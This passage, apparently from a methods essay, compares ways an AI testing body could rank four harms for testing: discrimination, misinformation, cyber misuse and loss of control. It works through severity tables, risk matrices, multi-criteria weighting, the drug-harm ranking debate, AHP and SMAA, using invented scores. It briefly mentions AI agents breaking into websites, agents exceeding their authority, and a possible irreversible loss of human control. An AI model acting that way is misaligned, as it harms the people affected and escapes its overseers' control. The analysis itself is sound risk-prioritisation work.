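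The equivalences are more questionable in the intangible columns. "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" counts as minor harm, on the same row as losing $10,000. "Apartheid-like conditions" is on the same row as losing $100 million. Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries in a row may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also point out that the experts needed some table, and say they used the best one they could find. This is fair, and a rough table that everyone can criticise is better than 272 private ones. But a testing body that adopted the ratings would also be accepting the exchange rates between harms that the table implies.

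MIT FutureTech also told the experts it surveyed to rate an event that does several kinds of damage at the highest level it reaches in any column. An attack that kills 50 people, costs $50 million and violates the rights of thousands gets the same rating as one that costs $50 million and does no other harm. The rule avoids adding deaths to rights violations, but only by ignoring every column except the worst.

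The biased recruitment tool and the three-day hospital attack compared earlier fall at the same level. A hospital that can't function is an example of substantial damage to infrastructure. Rejecting 10,000 qualified people because of their ethnic background is arguably "widespread" discrimination, which is also substantial, although someone who called it "systemic" could put it one level lower. Two harms at the same level aren't necessarily equally bad, since financial losses within this level can differ by a factor of 100.

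### Why likelihood-and-severity grids misrank risks

Many organisations rate risks on a grid of likelihood against severity. Each square has a colour, and managers deal with the risks in red squares first. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that these grids can put risks in the wrong order even when everyone fills them in correctly.

A grid that colours risks by likelihood and size of loss can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose a grid has four squares and treats a likelihood below 50% as low and a loss below $50 million as low. A risk that is low on both is green, a risk that is high on only one is amber, and a risk that is high on both is red. A risk with a 40% chance of costing $40 million is green, with an expected loss of $16 million. A risk with a 10% chance of costing $60 million is amber, although its expected loss is only $6 million. A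 manager who went by colour would deal with the amber risk first.

Dividing the grid into more squares reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Cox found that the errors are worst when severe risks are unlikely and likely risks are mild, and that a grid can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. The four harms seem to fit this pattern closely. Biased chatbot answers are common and mostly do limited damage individually, while an unrecoverable loss of control would do enormous damage but may never happen.

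The Delphi experts avoided part of the problem by giving a probability for every severity level instead of picking one square, but averaging the levels brought much of it back. For example, a risk that is certain to do substantial harm would have an average severity of 3.0. A second risk, with a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe, would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 and rank lower. Yet by the table's own figures, the first risk can cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $40 billion (40% of $100 billion), which is at least 400 times as much.

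This happens because the average gives every step between levels the same weight. Moving from negligible to minor harm can mean losing one more dollar, while moving from severe to catastrophic means losing at least another $90 billion.

The real results show signs of the same distortion. Experts gave loss of control about a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe and false information 12.8%, yet false information had the higher average severity. The order would probably reverse on a scale that counted the full loss of money or lives in a catastrophe. The researchers also published how the experts spread their points across all five levels, and a testing body would learn more from those distributions than from the ranking.

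### Indices built from reported incidents

One way to avoid treating ordered severity levels as quantities is to use only their order. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes an index that does this. It uses reported AI incidents that people have sorted by type of harm, and a severity ranking that doesn't specify how much worse one level is than the next. The index measures concentration, meaning how unevenly the incidents are spread. By this measure, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the paper recommends addressing them first. Giudici and colleagues (2026) also build on ordered severity levels and reported incidents.

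The index is an improvement in one respect, because it doesn't use the size of the gaps between levels. Renumbering the levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 would not change the result. Its evidence is also about events that happened, unlike the Delphi panel's forecasts.

Concentration is different from importance, though. A type of harm could be highly concentrated because a few incidents of one kind drew a lot of attention, or spread evenly because it happened everywhere. Reports also depend on someone noticing the harm. A government notices when an agent breaks into its website, but a teenager whom a chatbot steers towards becoming a historian has no reason to suspect that it gave someone richer a different answer.

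The index has a more serious limit when it comes to loss of control. A harm that has never occurred adds nothing to the index, however bad it would be and however likely it is next year. The agent break-ins of 2026 would now count, but only as small incidents. An index like this can help a testing body see where harm is already building up, but a body that used it to divide its whole budget would not test for a disaster until one had happened.

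### One unit for all four harms

The remaining possibility is to skip levels and measure everything in a unit that people already use. The three obvious candidates are money, the DALY (which counts healthy years lost), and life satisfaction. Researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. One point on this scale for one person for one year is a *wellbeing-adjusted life year*, or WELLBY. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices.

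The recruitment tool and the hospital attack make a good test. The numbers here are invented but not outlandish. Suppose that each of the 10,000 rejected applicants loses £5,000 in pay and is half a point less satisfied with life for six months, and that 200 of them have depression during that time, with a disability weight of 0.4. Suppose also that the attack costs the hospital £15 million in repairs and cancelled operations, and leaves ten patients with damage that lasts 30 years, has a disability weight of 0.2 and lowers their life satisfaction by one point.

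| Unit | Biased hiring | Hospital attack | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DALYs** | 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40 | 10 × 30 × 0.2 = 60 | Hospital attack |
| **Money** | 10,000 × £5,000 = £50 million | £15 million, with no price on the injuries | Biased hiring |
| **WELLBYs** | 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500 | 10 × 30 × 1 = 300 | Biased hiring, by a factor of eight |

The facts are the same in every row, and the choice of unit determines which harm counts as worse. DALYs give more weight to serious injuries to a few people, while WELLBYs capture a small disappointment spread over thousands.

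The totals for biased hiring also leave out the applicants who were hired instead. Employers still filled their vacancies, so these applicants got the pay and satisfaction that the rejected ones lost. If the calculation includes them, their gains cancel most of the losses, leaving mainly the loss from hiring less suitable people. The hospital attack then looks worse than biased hiring in all three units. One of the Delphi experts noticed this problem while rating AI systems that work better for some groups than for others. The expert wrote that some companies would gain from the difference and asked, "Is that to be interpreted as a wash?"

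Most people would say that the employers wronged the rejected applicants by turning them down because of their ethnic background, and that the good luck of the people hired instead doesn't make up for it. Like QALYs, all three units measure only some of the effects of the wrong, not the wrong itself. An applicant who never finds out why they were rejected is as satisfied as if the rejection had been fair. People who have faced discrimination all their lives may have adjusted their expectations and report the same satisfaction as everyone else.

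Monetary estimates are still useful for part of the damage. Another Delphi expert put the cost of biased decisions in recruitment, insurance and lending at more than $2 billion a year. An estimate like that can show a finance ministry that the problem is large, as long as nobody assumes it covers all of the harm.

How well each scale measures the harm from misinformation depends on what the falsehood is about. DALYs can measure the damage from false medical advice, and money can measure the losses from a fake investment. Health measures can't capture the harm from false stories that change the result of an election, and it is hard to put in money too. Economists could try to price the winning side's policies, but the answer would depend on whether they thought those policies were good, and voters would have lost the chance to make an informed choice either way. Life satisfaction gives the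 oddest results, because a comforting falsehood can make people more satisfied and so count as a benefit.

Cyber misuse is the harm best measured in money, because its victims often lose money. A total in pounds doesn't show whether they could afford the loss, although a measure of life satisfaction would capture some of that. The harm from stolen medical records is hard to measure in any unit. Strangers have read the patients' files, but the patients may not become ill, lose money or ever learn of the theft.

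For the worst case of loss of control, the total in any of these units depends on a guessed probability. If the chance of losing all eight billion people is one in a million each year, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year, or about $110 billion at $13.7 million a life. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 800,000 deaths a year, or about $11 trillion. Raising the guess a hundredfold therefore moves loss of control from the same range as other large problems to far ahead of nearly all of them.

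Money is also hard to use for harms as large as human extinction. The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Multiplying it by everyone alive gives about $110 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year and far more than people would or could pay. DALYs, money and WELLBYs can also miss harms that people survive. If AI systems ran the world competently and nobody could overrule them, people might be healthy, prosperous and satisfied with their lives. A tester using these units would find little or no harm, even though people would have permanently lost the power to change how they were governed.

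## Scoring and weighting several criteria

Money, DALYs and life satisfaction each leave out part of what makes a harm bad. With multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a group can use several measures and ask its members how much a step on one matters compared with a step on another. Their answers still set exchange rates between harms, but the group has to choose those rates openly.

The most common version of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) adds up weighted scores. The American decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave it its standard form in a 1976 book. The Green Book, the British Treasury's rules for appraising public spending, allows MCDA only for cutting a long list of options down to a short one. A government supplement, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, requires officials to use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness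 analysis after that. Cost-benefit analysis needs a common unit, which the four AI harms lack, so a testing body would have to keep using MCDA after shortlisting, beyond what the Treasury recommends.

### How the additive model works

The group first agrees on the options and the criteria for judging them. It then scores every option on each criterion, usually giving 0 to the lowest option and 100 to the highest. The others score in between, according to how much the differences matter to the people scoring. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, uses the example of choosing a house. If moving from the edge of a city to the middle zone would make a buyer two-thirds as happy as moving from the edge to the centre, the middle zone scores 67. These scores are value judgements, so two people can agree on every fact and still give different scores.

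Criteria should be given *swing weights*, which reflect how much the move from 0 to 100 on one criterion matters compared with the same move on another. General judgments about whether safety is more important than cost are the wrong basis for weights, though people make them readily. Morton considers a question like "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed. It makes sense to ask how much to pay for a device that saves a certain number of lives, and swing weights likewise compare specific changes. The Green Book supplement gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

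An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight for that criterion:

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

The scores below are invented. *Worst-case size* is how bad a harm could become, *harm already occurring* is how much damage it does now, and *unequal burden* is how much more it harms some groups than others.

| Invented scores | Worst-case size | Harm already occurring | Unequal burden |
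|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| **Misinformation** | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| **Cyber misuse** | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| **Loss of control** | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0 doesn't mean there is no harm. Discrimination scores 0 for worst-case size only because its worst case is the least bad of the four, and loss of control scores 0 for harm already occurring because its incidents so far have been small.

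To set the weights, an official imagines a harm area that scores 0 on everything and decides which single move to 100 would make it most serious. Say the official picks worst-case size, and thinks the move on harm already occurring matters half as much and the move on unequal burden a sixth as much. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The total for cyber misuse is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 62, which puts it narrowly first. Colleagues with other priorities get very different results from the same scores:

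| Weights, in the order of the criteria above | Discrimination | Misinformation | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 34 | 58 | **62** | 60 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | **72** | 64 | 46 | 20 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 18 | 46 | 64 | **80** |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 50 | **70** | 60 | 40 |

The officials agree on all twelve scores, but each of the four harms ranks first under a different set of weights. They disagree only about the weights, which is useful to know because people who argue about priorities often think they disagree about the facts.

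The table also shows that a small change in weights can reverse a narrow lead. In the first row, moving slightly more than 0.02 of the weight from harm already occurring to worst-case size would put loss of control ahead of cyber misuse. In a similar example in the Green Book supplement, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5, but a small change in weights puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, the supplement lists one of C's scores as 40 in an early table and 80 in the later ones. If 40 is right, C gets only 75 after the change and A stays first, so an error in copying a score can affect the ranking as much as a disagreement over weights.

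People can also disagree about values when they set the scores. Giving cyber misuse a score of 70 for worst-case size implies that its worst case is most of the way from entrenched unfairness to a catastrophe nobody can reverse. An official who counted only deaths might score it below 1, since a terrible cyberattack might kill thousands of people and a complete loss of control could kill billions. Even a score of 1 would lower cyber misuse's total under the first set of weights from 62 to about 21.

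The 70 may partly reflect a known weakness in how people judge size. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe surveys in which people offered similar amounts of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. Few people feel a hundred times worse about losing a hundred times as many birds, so someone who scores catastrophes by how bad they feel will give catastrophes of very different sizes scores that are too close together.

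### When adding is legitimate

Adding scores works only if the value of a step on one criterion doesn't depend on how the option does on the others. Decision analysts call this *preferential independence*. For two criteria, Morton describes an exact test called the Reidemeister condition. Roughly, if two improvements on one criterion are equally valuable at one level of the other criterion, they must be equally valuable at every level. Any additive formula passes this test because the other criterion contributes the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Under some technical assumptions, passing the test also guarantees that an additive formula exists.

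Preferences often fail the test for using an additive model. In Morton's example, a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about having the second once they have the first. An additive model would count both in full. The buyer can fix this by replacing the two criteria with one, access to places for exercise, but that kind of fix doesn't always work. Perfect health for no extra time is worth nothing, and adding separate points for health and time can't represent that, so the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) multiplies them.

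The invented example fails too, because an unequal burden matters a lot when the harm is serious and very little when it is trivial, but the additive model gives it the same number of points in both cases. A fault that made a chatbot's answers arrive a fraction of a second later for one ethnic group would score 100 for unequal burden and around 0 on the other two criteria. Under the second set of weights, its total would be about 40, twice the total for loss of control. A testing body could fix the model by replacing two of the criteria with one, such as the amount of harm that falls on disadvantaged groups, or by multiplying the amount of harm by a factor for how unequal it is.

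### From a ranking to hours of testing

Dividing a testing budget in proportion to the totals makes each harm's share depend on where the scale for worst-case size happens to start. In the first row of the table, the totals add up to 214, so discrimination, with 34, would get 16% of the hours. If the scale started at no harm at all, the same official, with the same judgments, might score the worst cases of discrimination, misinformation, cyber misuse and loss of control at 50, 70, 85 and 100. The gaps between the scores would be half as wide, so the weight would have to double to 1.2 for each gap to count as much as before. Every total would go up by 60 and the ranking would stay the same, but discrimination would get 21% of the hours.

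The totals form an interval scale, like Celsius, which is enough for ranking the harms but not for dividing hours in proportion.

To divide a budget, Morton instead recommends that managers divide each option's weighted benefit by its cost and fund the options with the highest ratios until the budget runs out. The options have to be things the organisation could do, such as testing plans, and doing nothing has to score 0. With 400 hours available, two separate 200-hour plans worth 40 points each are a better choice than one 400-hour plan worth 60 points. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, similarly recommends keeping cost out of the scoring and weighting and comparing it with benefit afterwards.

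### Twenty drugs on sixteen criteria

The best-known use of the additive model on different kinds of harm is a ranking of drugs that David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published in 2010. A committee of specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. Alcohol had the highest overall score, 72, followed by heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54. Powder cocaine scored 27, tobacco 26 and the sedative GHB 19.

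Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that the whole exercise was misguided. Among other things, they objected that the committee had judged harm to users per person but harm to others mainly as a national total, and had then added the two with weights of 0.46 and 0.54. Tobacco and GHB both scored 37 for harm to users, while for harm to others tobacco scored 17 and GHB 2. Tobacco's total was therefore 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17, or about 26, only a third higher than GHB's, even though Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users.

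Phillips later told an American panel that earlier panels had taken the number of users into account. That seems hard to reconcile with the committee giving tobacco and GHB the same score for harm to users. A testing body could easily make the same mistake if it judged biased career advice by its effect on one teenager but cyber misuse by its total cost to the economy.

Caulkins and colleagues also showed that the drug criteria aren't independent. A substance that people can't stop taking but that does no damage, like water, isn't much of a threat to society, and neither is a deadly substance with no appeal, like arsenic. A drug that is both addictive and damaging is a serious threat, and adding separate points for the two qualities understates the danger of the combination.

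Their broadest objection was that ranking drugs answers the wrong question. "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies," they wrote. Alcohol may do the most harm, but banning it wouldn't make that harm disappear, and could lead to gang violence like America's under Prohibition. A government also can't decide on each drug separately. If it banned every drug that scored above 40, it would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack. Testing plans can interact too. For example, a cyber evaluation led to the AI Security Institute's July 2026 evidence about agents exceeding their authority.

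Caulkins and colleagues proposed replacing the single score with a *harm matrix*, a table with a row for each drug under a particular policy and a column for each kind of harm. Policymakers would see that heroin kills many people by overdose, while smoking kills far more people slowly, and would weigh the harms themselves.

Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) summarises Nutt's reply and several other commentaries. Nutt defended an earlier, 2007 version of the ranking as imperfect but "good enough to be useful", and pointed out that drug laws already put each drug at a single point on a scale. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, added that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, so even a flawed ranking would be a great improvement. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public finds several dimensions hard to grasp, experts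 should help people understand them instead of accepting the difficulty.

Nutt's point about the law is good, because a legislature that sorts drugs into classes has to decide where each drug goes. The point is less helpful to a testing body, which doesn't have to sort harms into classes and can publish a table of scores without adding them up.

The ranking has held up fairly well when others have repeated it. At a two-day meeting in July 2024, 17 American experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria (Broman, 2026). Fentanyl came first with a score of 90, and alcohol came fifth with 73. For the drugs that both countries scored, the American and British results had a correlation of 0.87. The two exercises weren't fully independent, because Phillips ran the American meeting and the panel started from the British criteria.

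Changing the weights made little difference to the American ranking. Fentanyl stayed first even when the researchers gave no weight to deaths from a single use, the harm it is best known for. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* likewise found that using weights from European experts barely changed its ranking of drugs.

That stability probably wouldn't carry over to AI harms. Weights matter little when the worst options are bad in nearly every way, as fentanyl and heroin are. In the invented example, loss of control ranks highest on one criterion and lowest on the other two, and discrimination is almost the reverse, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the weights. Some of the agreement about drugs may also come from the affect heuristic. Morton and Fasolo explain that people sometimes decide whether a thing is good or bad overall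 and then fill in the separate scores to match. Stable results also don't show that the weights are right. Broman writes that "data cannot provide weights", because somebody has to judge how much each difference matters.

### How weights go wrong

Experiments have found that people's weights fail to match their values in several ways, one of which is that people pay too little attention to the range of each criterion. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, give the example of a new option that widens the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options from €100,000 to €500,000. Cost should then get more weight, but people in experiments don't increase its weight enough. Morton and Fasolo report that the problem is worst when people rate importance directly. Swing weights reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

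Suppose the testing body loses early access to models and drops loss of control from its list of four harms. Cyber misuse now has the highest worst case, so its score on that criterion rises from 70 to 100. It also has the lowest scores on the other two criteria, so both become 0. The range for worst-case size is now 70% as wide as before, the range for harm already occurring 40%, and the range for unequal burden 80%. The weights should shrink in the same proportions, which makes them 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13 after rescaling them to add up to 1.

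| | Original totals | Loss of control dropped, old weights | Loss of control dropped, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | 34 | 25 | 23 |
| **Misinformation** | 58 | **67** | 61 |
| **Cyber misuse** | **62** | 60 | **68** |

An official who keeps the old weights will conclude that misinformation is now worse than cyber misuse, although neither harm has changed. The mistake is easy to make because "worst-case size gets 0.6" sounds like a permanent rule, but the weight was only a judgement about one particular range.

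People also tend to give a criterion more weight when it is split in two. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five studies of this *splitting bias*, and all five found it. Some participants showed it even after researchers had told them to avoid it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by giving every criterion the same weight and then adjust too little. If harm already occurring is one of three criteria, it starts with a third of the weight. Splitting it into harm to individuals and harm to institutions makes four criteria, and those two together start with half. In the invented example, raising the weight on harm already occurring from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowering the weight on worst-case size by the same amount would put misinformation ahead of cyber misuse, by 64 to 61.

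Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and can't show that any one person is biased. Most of the experiments also used students making hypothetical decisions.

Marttunen and colleagues therefore examined 61 real environmental and energy projects. Nearly all of them had set weights in stages, first for broad headings such as "environment" and "economy" and then for the criteria under each heading. Here the bias works the other way, because a criterion under a crowded heading shares that heading's weight with more criteria. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights the researchers could compare, criteria under the heading with the fewest entries had a higher average weight than those under the heading with the most. Some of these differences may be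 deliberate, since analysts might leave an important criterion such as cost undivided.

The person who draws up the list of criteria can influence the result before anyone has discussed values. If a list has five criteria for physical and financial damage and one for fairness, people who weight all six at once will probably give fairness too little weight, while people who first divide the weight between damage and fairness may give it too much. A testing body can check for this by collecting weights both ways and asking people to explain any large difference.

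### When a new option reverses the order

Thomas Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) is one of the main alternatives to the additive method described above. Of the 61 projects that Marttunen and colleagues studied, 20 used it. People compare options two at a time and say how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. In the standard version, the options' scores on each criterion must add up to 1, so adding an option lowers the scores of all the existing ones by uneven amounts.

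In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that this can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a testing body compares a cyber plan with a discrimination plan on two criteria, weighted 0.55 and 0.45. The cyber plan is three times as good on the first criterion, so it scores 0.75 and the discrimination plan 0.25. The discrimination plan is three times as good on the second, so it scores 0.75 and the cyber plan 0.25. With the weights applied, the cyber plan wins by 0.525 to 0.475.

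Then another team submits an identical copy of the cyber plan. On the first criterion, the two cyber plans now score 3/7 each and the discrimination plan 1/7. On the second, the cyber plans score 1/5 each and the discrimination plan 3/5. Each cyber plan totals 0.55 × 3/7 + 0.45 × 1/5, or about 0.326, and the discrimination plan totals about 0.349, so adding the copy has moved the discrimination plan into first place.

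Changes other than adding copies can also reverse rankings. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) describes reversals after someone adds an option that is clearly worse than the others or makes the worst option even worse. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) discusses how removing a criterion that doesn't distinguish between the options can change their order.

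Defenders of the AHP reply that reversals are sometimes reasonable. A diner might order steak in an unfamiliar restaurant but change to another dish on hearing that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, because that suggests a skilled chef. An option can also lose value by becoming common. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals don't invalidate the method but do limit the situations it suits. It doesn't seem to suit choosing between testing plans, because a duplicate proposal adds no information about either harm and so shouldn't affect which harm comes first.

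*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes adjusting the weights whenever the scores are rescaled, which also corrects the mistake over the dropped harm. A simpler precaution is to define 0 and 100 on each criterion in advance, without reference to the options on the list. A late proposal then doesn't change the other proposals' scores.

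## Methods that avoid a full set of weights

In the scored example, officials who agreed on all twelve scores could still put any of the four harms first by choosing different weights. Several methods do not require a full set of weights, but most of them either leave the choice open or settle it with some number other than a weight.

### Dominance and cut-offs

One option *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Evaluators can drop a dominated option without choosing weights, because it cannot rank first under any set of positive weights.

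In the example, this rule drops none of the four harms. Loss of control has the highest score for worst-case size, misinformation for harm already occurring, and discrimination for unequal burden. Cyber misuse doesn't have the highest score on any criterion, but it scores higher than discrimination and misinformation on worst-case size, and higher than loss of control on the other two criteria.

Dominance usually eliminates few or no options when criteria conflict, because each extra criterion gives a weak option another chance to survive. Removing a criterion has the opposite effect. Without the unequal burden criterion, misinformation would beat discrimination 40 to 0 and 100 to 80 on the remaining criteria, so dominance would remove discrimination from the options. The result of even the most cautious method therefore depends on who wrote the list of criteria. Dominance is more useful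 for comparing similar testing plans, such as the full and reduced cyber plans.

*Cut-offs* eliminate many more harms. The testing body sets a minimum score for each criterion and admits a harm only if it meets all of them. In the example, a minimum of 10 on all three criteria would leave only misinformation and cyber misuse. A minimum of 30 would leave only misinformation, and a minimum of 50 would eliminate every harm.

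The AI Security Institute's selection factors can be read as cut-offs, although the institute doesn't present them that way. Cyber misuse and loss of control plausibly pass on severity, dependence on the most advanced AI, and the need for a government-backed body. Discrimination might pass the first test, but it fails the second and probably the third.

On this reading, strict cut-offs exclude discrimination before anyone compares it with other harms. The institute says its list may change as it learns more about how severe and common different risks are. But under strict cut-offs, no evidence of severity could bring discrimination back, because it failed on a different criterion. A cut-off is easier to defend when it concerns what an organisation is able or legally allowed to do, since a harm's importance cannot make up for a lack of access or authority. It is hard to defend when it excludes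 a harm that falls just short on one criterion but is enormous on another.

### Strict priority and minimum shares

A testing body could give one harm *strict priority*, much as a dictionary lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. It would only need to rank the harms by importance, without assigning them numbers.

Suppose loss of control comes first. Under strict priority, the body keeps testing for it as long as one more hour would reveal anything at all. After 5,000 hours, the next hundred might make an estimate only very slightly more precise. The body must still spend them on loss of control, even if they might uncover a way for novices to shut down hospitals if spent on another harm. Testers can nearly always reword a prompt or let an agent run for longer, so the other three harms might never get any testing.

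Giving one harm strict priority still implies an exchange rate, which is infinite. No reduction in other harms, however large, could justify giving up the smallest gain on the favoured one. Few people who say that catastrophic risks come first would accept this. A more sensible version gives loss of control priority until the evidence reaches a stated standard, then moves on to other harms. The difficult decision is where to set that standard.

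*Minimum shares* avoid the extreme result by reserving some effort for every harm. A body with 10,000 hours might reserve 1,000 for each of the four harms and divide the other 6,000 as it thinks best. In 2018 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy expected to recommend similar minimums for its own spending. At least 50% of its available capital would go to work aimed at the long-term future, and at least $50 million a year each to policy causes and scientific research.

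One reason to set a minimum for each harm is that a body that closes its discrimination team can't quickly rebuild it if a new model turns out to be badly biased. But equal minimums don't give equal coverage. A thousand hours would be more than enough to repeat the career-advice experiment, yet might not be enough to build one realistic mock network. Minimums also take up more of the budget as the list of harms grows, and ten harms with a minimum of 10% each would take up all of it. Dividing one harm into two would also double its guaranteed share.

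### Outranking

In *outranking* methods, analysts compare options in pairs, treating each criterion as a vote. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* traces them to France in the late 1960s, where analysts had run into difficulties using weighted scores on practical problems. Bernard Roy developed the best-known family, ELECTRE.

In the oldest version, ELECTRE I, each criterion has a number of votes. Option x outranks option y if it passes two tests. It passes the *concordance* test if the criteria on which it does at least as well as y hold a large enough share of the votes. It passes the *veto* test if no criterion favours y by more than a set amount.

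Suppose the three criteria in the example have one vote each, an option needs 60% of the votes, and a gap of more than 50 points on worst-case size is a veto. The other two criteria have no veto. In each pair below, the first harm wins by two votes to one:

| Pair | Gap on the criterion that disagrees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Misinformation over discrimination** | 60, on unequal burden | Stands |
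| **Misinformation over cyber misuse** | 30, on worst-case size | Stands |
| **Cyber misuse over loss of control** | 30, on worst-case size | Stands |
| **Misinformation over loss of control** | 60, on worst-case size | Vetoed |
| **Discrimination over cyber misuse** | 70, on worst-case size | Vetoed |
| **Discrimination over loss of control** | 100, on worst-case size | Vetoed |

Misinformation outranks cyber misuse and cyber misuse outranks loss of control, but misinformation doesn't outrank loss of control. Neither harm in a vetoed pair outranks the other, as expected if some harms are incomparable. ELECTRE I then looks for a shortlist of options that don't outrank one another but together outrank every option left out. Here the shortlist is misinformation and loss of control.

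The votes are not exchange rates, so unlike swing weights, they do not have to change when the range of scores changes. The concordance test uses only the order of the options on each criterion. Votes of 40, 30 and 30 would give the same result as equal votes, because any two criteria would still reach 60%. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists as one of the family's attractions that analysts can weigh reasons for and against an option without putting its performance on a common scale.

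The veto threshold now determines much of what the weights determined before. Raising it from 50 to 65 would let misinformation outrank loss of control, leaving only misinformation on the shortlist. Lowering it to 25 would add cyber misuse to the original two. To set a veto, Bouyssou suggests imagining an option that beats its rival on every criterion but one, where it is among the worst and the rival is among the best, and asking whether it should still win. An official who answers that question for worst-case size is making a judgment about how much a catastrophe matters relative to the other criteria. Bouyssou doesn't think there are "true" votes or thresholds to discover, and recommends testing how much the result changes across plausible values.

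A second family, PROMETHEE, also compares options in pairs, but converts each gap in scores into a strength of preference between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the strengths by weights and adds up each option's wins and losses. If the strength rises in proportion to the gap, the final ranking is the same as the ranking by weighted totals. A testing body that chose PROMETHEE to avoid the additive model could therefore end up using that model without noticing.

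### Trying every possible set of weights

Another approach is to examine the results of every possible set of weights instead of choosing one. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced this method, called stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, for groups whose members don't want to state their preferences. It calculates the share of all possible weights under which each option ranks first. It also averages those weights for each option. These averages, called central weights, describe the typical values of someone who would choose that option. *SMAA-2* extends the analysis from first place to every rank.

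For the scored example, suppose that every combination of three weights adding up to 1 is equally likely:

| | Comes first | Comes last | Central weights: worst case, already occurring, unequal burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | 43.5% | 26.3% | 0.19, 0.26, 0.55 |
| **Misinformation** | 32.6% | 2.9% | 0.28, 0.57, 0.15 |
| **Loss of control** | 18.9% | 70.8% | 0.70, 0.12, 0.18 |
| **Cyber misuse** | 5.0% | 0% | 0.56, 0.28, 0.16 |

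The last two rows show why it helps to look beyond first place. Cyber misuse rarely ranks first, but no set of weights puts it alone in last place. Loss of control ranks first nearly four times as often, but it ranks last in most of the other cases. A committee that wants an option none of its members would consider a waste might therefore choose cyber misuse.

The 43.5% in the first column is the share of imaginary officials who would rank discrimination as the worst harm, if their values were spread evenly over all the possibilities. Those possibilities depend on which criteria are on the list. The figure is not the probability that discrimination is the worst harm, nor the share of real people who think so, since nobody has been surveyed.

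If the list left out unequal burden, discrimination would never come first, because misinformation would dominate it. Misinformation would come first under 57.1% of the weights, loss of control under 33.3% and cyber misuse under 9.5%. If the list instead divided worst-case size into two criteria, such as deaths and irreversibility, and every harm kept its old score on both, loss of control would rise from 18.9% to 39.8% and overtake discrimination, which would fall to 24.7%. Drawing the weights evenly gives every criterion the same weight on average, so dividing a criterion increases its combined weight, as the splitting bias does when people set the weights. Choosing the criteria therefore also influences the weights, but less visibly than setting them directly.

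The method is more useful when people can agree on something about the weights. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from a European project on the safety of medicines, applied it to the drug rimonabant using several kinds of information, including ranges for the weights and a simple order of importance. Suppose the officials in the example agree only that worst-case size deserves the largest of the three weights. Loss of control would then come first in 56.7% of cases, misinformation in 22.9%, cyber misuse in 14.9% and discrimination in 5.6%. This fairly modest agreement moves discrimination from first place to last, so the officials would do well to focus their debate on it.

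### Why rankings alone are not enough

Many committees would find it easier to rank the harms on each criterion and then combine the rankings. This avoids both scores and weights, but the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on the limits of voting methods also applies to it.

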